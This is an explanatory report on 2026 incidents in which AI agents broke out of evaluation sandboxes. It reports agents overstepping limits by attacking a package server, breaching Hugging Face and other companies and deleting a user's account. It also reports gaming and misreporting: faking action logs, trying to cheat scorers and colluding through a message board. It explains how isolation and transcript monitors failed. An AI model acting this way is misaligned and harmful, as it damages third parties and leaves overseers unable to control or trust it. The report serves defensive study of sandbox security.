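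A virtual machine is normally a stronger design than a hardened container, but the virtual machine failed in this test and the container held in Escape's. The most likely explanation is that Trail of Bits put more effort into its attack. It used a model built for security work and let it run for hours, while Escape's agents could spend no more than $2. Nothing in the two tests suggests that a container would have lasted longer than the virtual machine against the same attack.

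New flaws in this kind of software will probably keep appearing. Fanthomme's article mentions one that the Chinese technology company Tencent found with help from its AI system Corvus. The flaw had been in the Linux kernel for about nine years, and in one setup it let a virtual machine write to the memory of the host program running it.

Trail of Bits recommends software designed to have few places to attack, such as Firecracker, along with fast updates, a fresh environment for each task, and a limit on how long the agent can run. An agent in a payroll sandbox that lasts a few minutes has much less time to find a new flaw than an agent with 12 hours. The time limit doesn't help if the attacker has already written the exploit and put it in the spreadsheet. In that case, a payroll developer using a hosted sandbox depends on the provider having already updated the host.

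## What happened when AI models were tested in sandboxes thought to be sealed?

In May 2026, during a training run, an OpenAI agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files stored on Google Drive, but it couldn't finish because it had no internet access. After many attempts, it tried to reach the internet by attacking the server that supplied its software packages. The attack failed, according to OpenAI's technical report on a much larger incident in July.

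The agent attacked the boundary because it blocked the agent's task. The spreadsheet contained no hidden instruction, and nobody had told the agent to escape, unlike in the container tests, where researchers did. A payroll developer therefore can't rule out an escape attempt just because every spreadsheet comes from a trusted colleague, since an agent that needs a missing library might look for its own way to get it.

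Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real companies' systems during tests in 2026. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases happened in cybersecurity evaluations, where misbehavior was more likely than in commercial code interpreters. The developers had asked the models to hack a practice target, switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and let some agents run for days. After the July incident, OpenAI ran preliminary tests in which it gave its models the instructions and software that come with Codex, and their tendency to attack systems outside their task fell by more than 99 percent. The rate of misbehavior in the evaluations is therefore a poor guide to how often a payroll agent would misbehave.

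The weaknesses in the boundaries are more relevant to commercial sandboxes. OpenAI's evaluation sandboxes got packages from an internal server, as some commercial ones do. Anthropic used an environment built by another company and didn't check every path out of it, and many customers of hosted sandboxes do the same.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July incident began in ExploitGym, an evaluation that gives an agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string. OpenAI intended each agent to work in its own container, with no direct internet connection and no contact with other agents. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server to reach the internet, then used credentials they found exposed there to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

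METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with OpenAI's cooperation, found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board on the package server. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Around 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public.

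The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from partial control of one server to administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions to their tasks, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything, so stolen answers would have added little. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject flags calculated this way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already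 had.

METR's explanation better accounts for why the attack continued after the agents had the flags. It is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. However, the three investigators had only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes.

### What failed at OpenAI?

The environment's main weakness was the package server, which had its own route to the internet. All the agents used this server, and their permission to install packages was enough to let them leave messages for one another.

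Many of the tasks were also probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other methods, and OpenAI found that they were more likely to join the board the longer it let them work.

OpenAI also missed several chances to stop them. In May, an internal team had seen agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an evaluation that was using the package server in the same way, but they decided not to stop it. Heavy agent traffic crashed the server on July 4, and OpenAI discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. The company fixed the flaw responsible and resumed testing on July 7, but agents began getting out through other flaws the next day. OpenAI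 did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

The agents did not have to attack another company. Their instructions allowed them to use only one specified flaw in the practice target. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined it because they expected the results to help with cheating and because they tended to help other agents. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around obstacles in unauthorised ways, and that this behaviour increased during one training run.

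In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, an agent had also made the log of its actions show one command while the sandbox ran another. METR found only small trials of this technique, and these seemed intended to fool the automated scorer, not people. Even so, a developer who relies on logs to find out what left a sandbox should collect them where the agent can't change them.

OpenAI responded by removing the package server from its research sandboxes and moving all of them into microVMs. It also initially blocked all outbound traffic, which is close to what a payroll developer gets by switching off E2B's network.

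### Four evaluations with the internet left on

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own evaluations. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems, and in August it found a fourth. Anthropic examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September. In all four, Claude was looking for a flag in a practice environment built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic's prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open.

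The four incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. The environments had problems besides the open connection, and the models reacted to them differently.

| Model | What else went wrong in the environment | What the model did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had no working way to abandon the task | Tried to give up eight times, then attacked outside machines that it took for part of the exercise | Gained administrator access to a system and read one person's information |
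| Claude Opus 4.7 | The fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company | Recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it | Downloaded user data and deleted a user's account |
| Internal research model | The practice target shut down partway through | Concluded that the internet was a replica, then stopped when it recognised a real company | Broke into one outside system |
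| Claude Mythos 5 | The exercise mentioned a package that nobody had published | Explained away signs that the internet was real | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database |

Meta and Google have confirmed similar cases. CNN reported Meta's in August 2026 (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express reported Google's in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*). The confirmations show that the problem isn't limited to two developers, but not how much of it came from faulty isolation and how much from the models' conduct.

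### Does misconfiguration explain the incidents?

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning the environment was more at fault than the model. Claude had been wrongly told that it was offline, and Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for Claude to treat what it found as a simulation. By September, the company had changed its view. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but it also found that the models had behaved recklessly and interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

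The change came partly from experiments on the recorded runs. Anthropic's researchers showed each result the model had received during the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the surrounding conversation. The copies classified 79 percent of the results as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated results that way in its reasoning only about 1 percent of the time.

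The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged it might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 percent. A mistaken belief about the environment therefore can't fully explain its behavior. The model abandoned that method of publishing the package when told outright in a message that the system was on the public internet, although in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

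Other models behaved differently at the same point, with the same connection open. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, while the newer Claude Opus 5 held back in all of them. This is good evidence that the choice of model matters, but not that Opus 5 is safe in general, because it almost never held back when the internal research model's run was replayed. Replays are also inherently limited, because the model continues from actions that another model took.

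Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as real, and permission affected its behavior more than further evidence did. It acted against the company in about 69 percent of unaltered replays and 67 percent of those in which the researchers added evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was prohibited reduced the rate to 23 percent, and a direct message from the user reduced it to zero. The original prompt had not specified which systems were off limits, so better instructions might have prevented this incident even with the connection open.

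However, instructions can become less effective as a task goes on. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays if it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. In the payroll case, a sentence telling the agent not to use the network might be dozens of steps old by the time the agent discovers that a library is missing. An offline sandbox blocks the connection no matter how many steps have passed.

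Misconfiguration explains even less of what happened at OpenAI, where the containers had no direct internet connection and the agents got out by attacking the software that enforced the limit. In another case, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test in which the model took a series of unauthorised actions. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, and that Anthropic considered its behaviour severe.

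Faulty isolation explains how Anthropic's four models could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them. Developers can control isolation more than they can control a model's conduct, and good isolation would have contained even the models that behaved worst.

Monitoring an agent is a weaker safeguard than isolating it. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts after a run, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, because the reasoning in the transcript led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

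### A sandbox weakened on purpose

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from a test of what its models do when a sandbox has a gap. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers the release of the newest model tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

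The figures probably come from Siren, an evaluation described later that month in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026). Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and puts something outside the sandbox that would help it finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but misbehaved there far less often than earlier models did.

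If these are the same test, 3.1 percent is not the rate at which Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary, because a model might reach outside, identify where it is and stop. The higher figure also matters to a payroll developer, since a single outside request can include someone's salary.

The researchers built in the weaknesses, as AISI did in its container benchmark, so neither figure measures how often Claude escapes in ordinary use. The comparison between models is more useful because the drop, from 39 percent to about 3 percent, is large.

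Developers can also make such behaviour less likely. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tested describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and having an automatic reviewer check its actions before they ran. They report that simple measures like these made models reach outside the sandbox up to 96 percent less often. An earlier Anthropic experiment suggests why a way to report problems might help. When researchers replayed the internal research model's run with a clear option to end a broken task without penalty, the model took it every time within four steps of discovering that its target was gone. A payroll agent could similarly have an approved way to report that it can't open a file.

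### When the model suspects a test

Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, in which case the 3.1 percent figure is too low.

Suspecting that an environment is simulated can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic built a simulated version of its hacking exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Opus 5 and 33 percent for the newer Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning described the environment as simulated, which it was. A model that would respect a real boundary might therefore cross a simulated one because it expects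 no harm, and the test would then overstate the danger. But the original incidents show that a model can also mistake the real internet for a simulation.

Opus 5.5 had almost the same result as Mythos 5.2, although its output apparently expressed suspicion less often. Suspicion therefore probably doesn't explain all of the improvement since Mythos 5. This evidence is weak, because a model's output doesn't always show what influenced its behavior.

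Tests by outsiders can reveal behaviour that a developer's own tests miss. In another set of simulations, Anthropic gave models ordinary software tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent and Mythos 5.1 in none. But Anthropic disclosed that an outside tester had seen Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident the company rated as low in severity.
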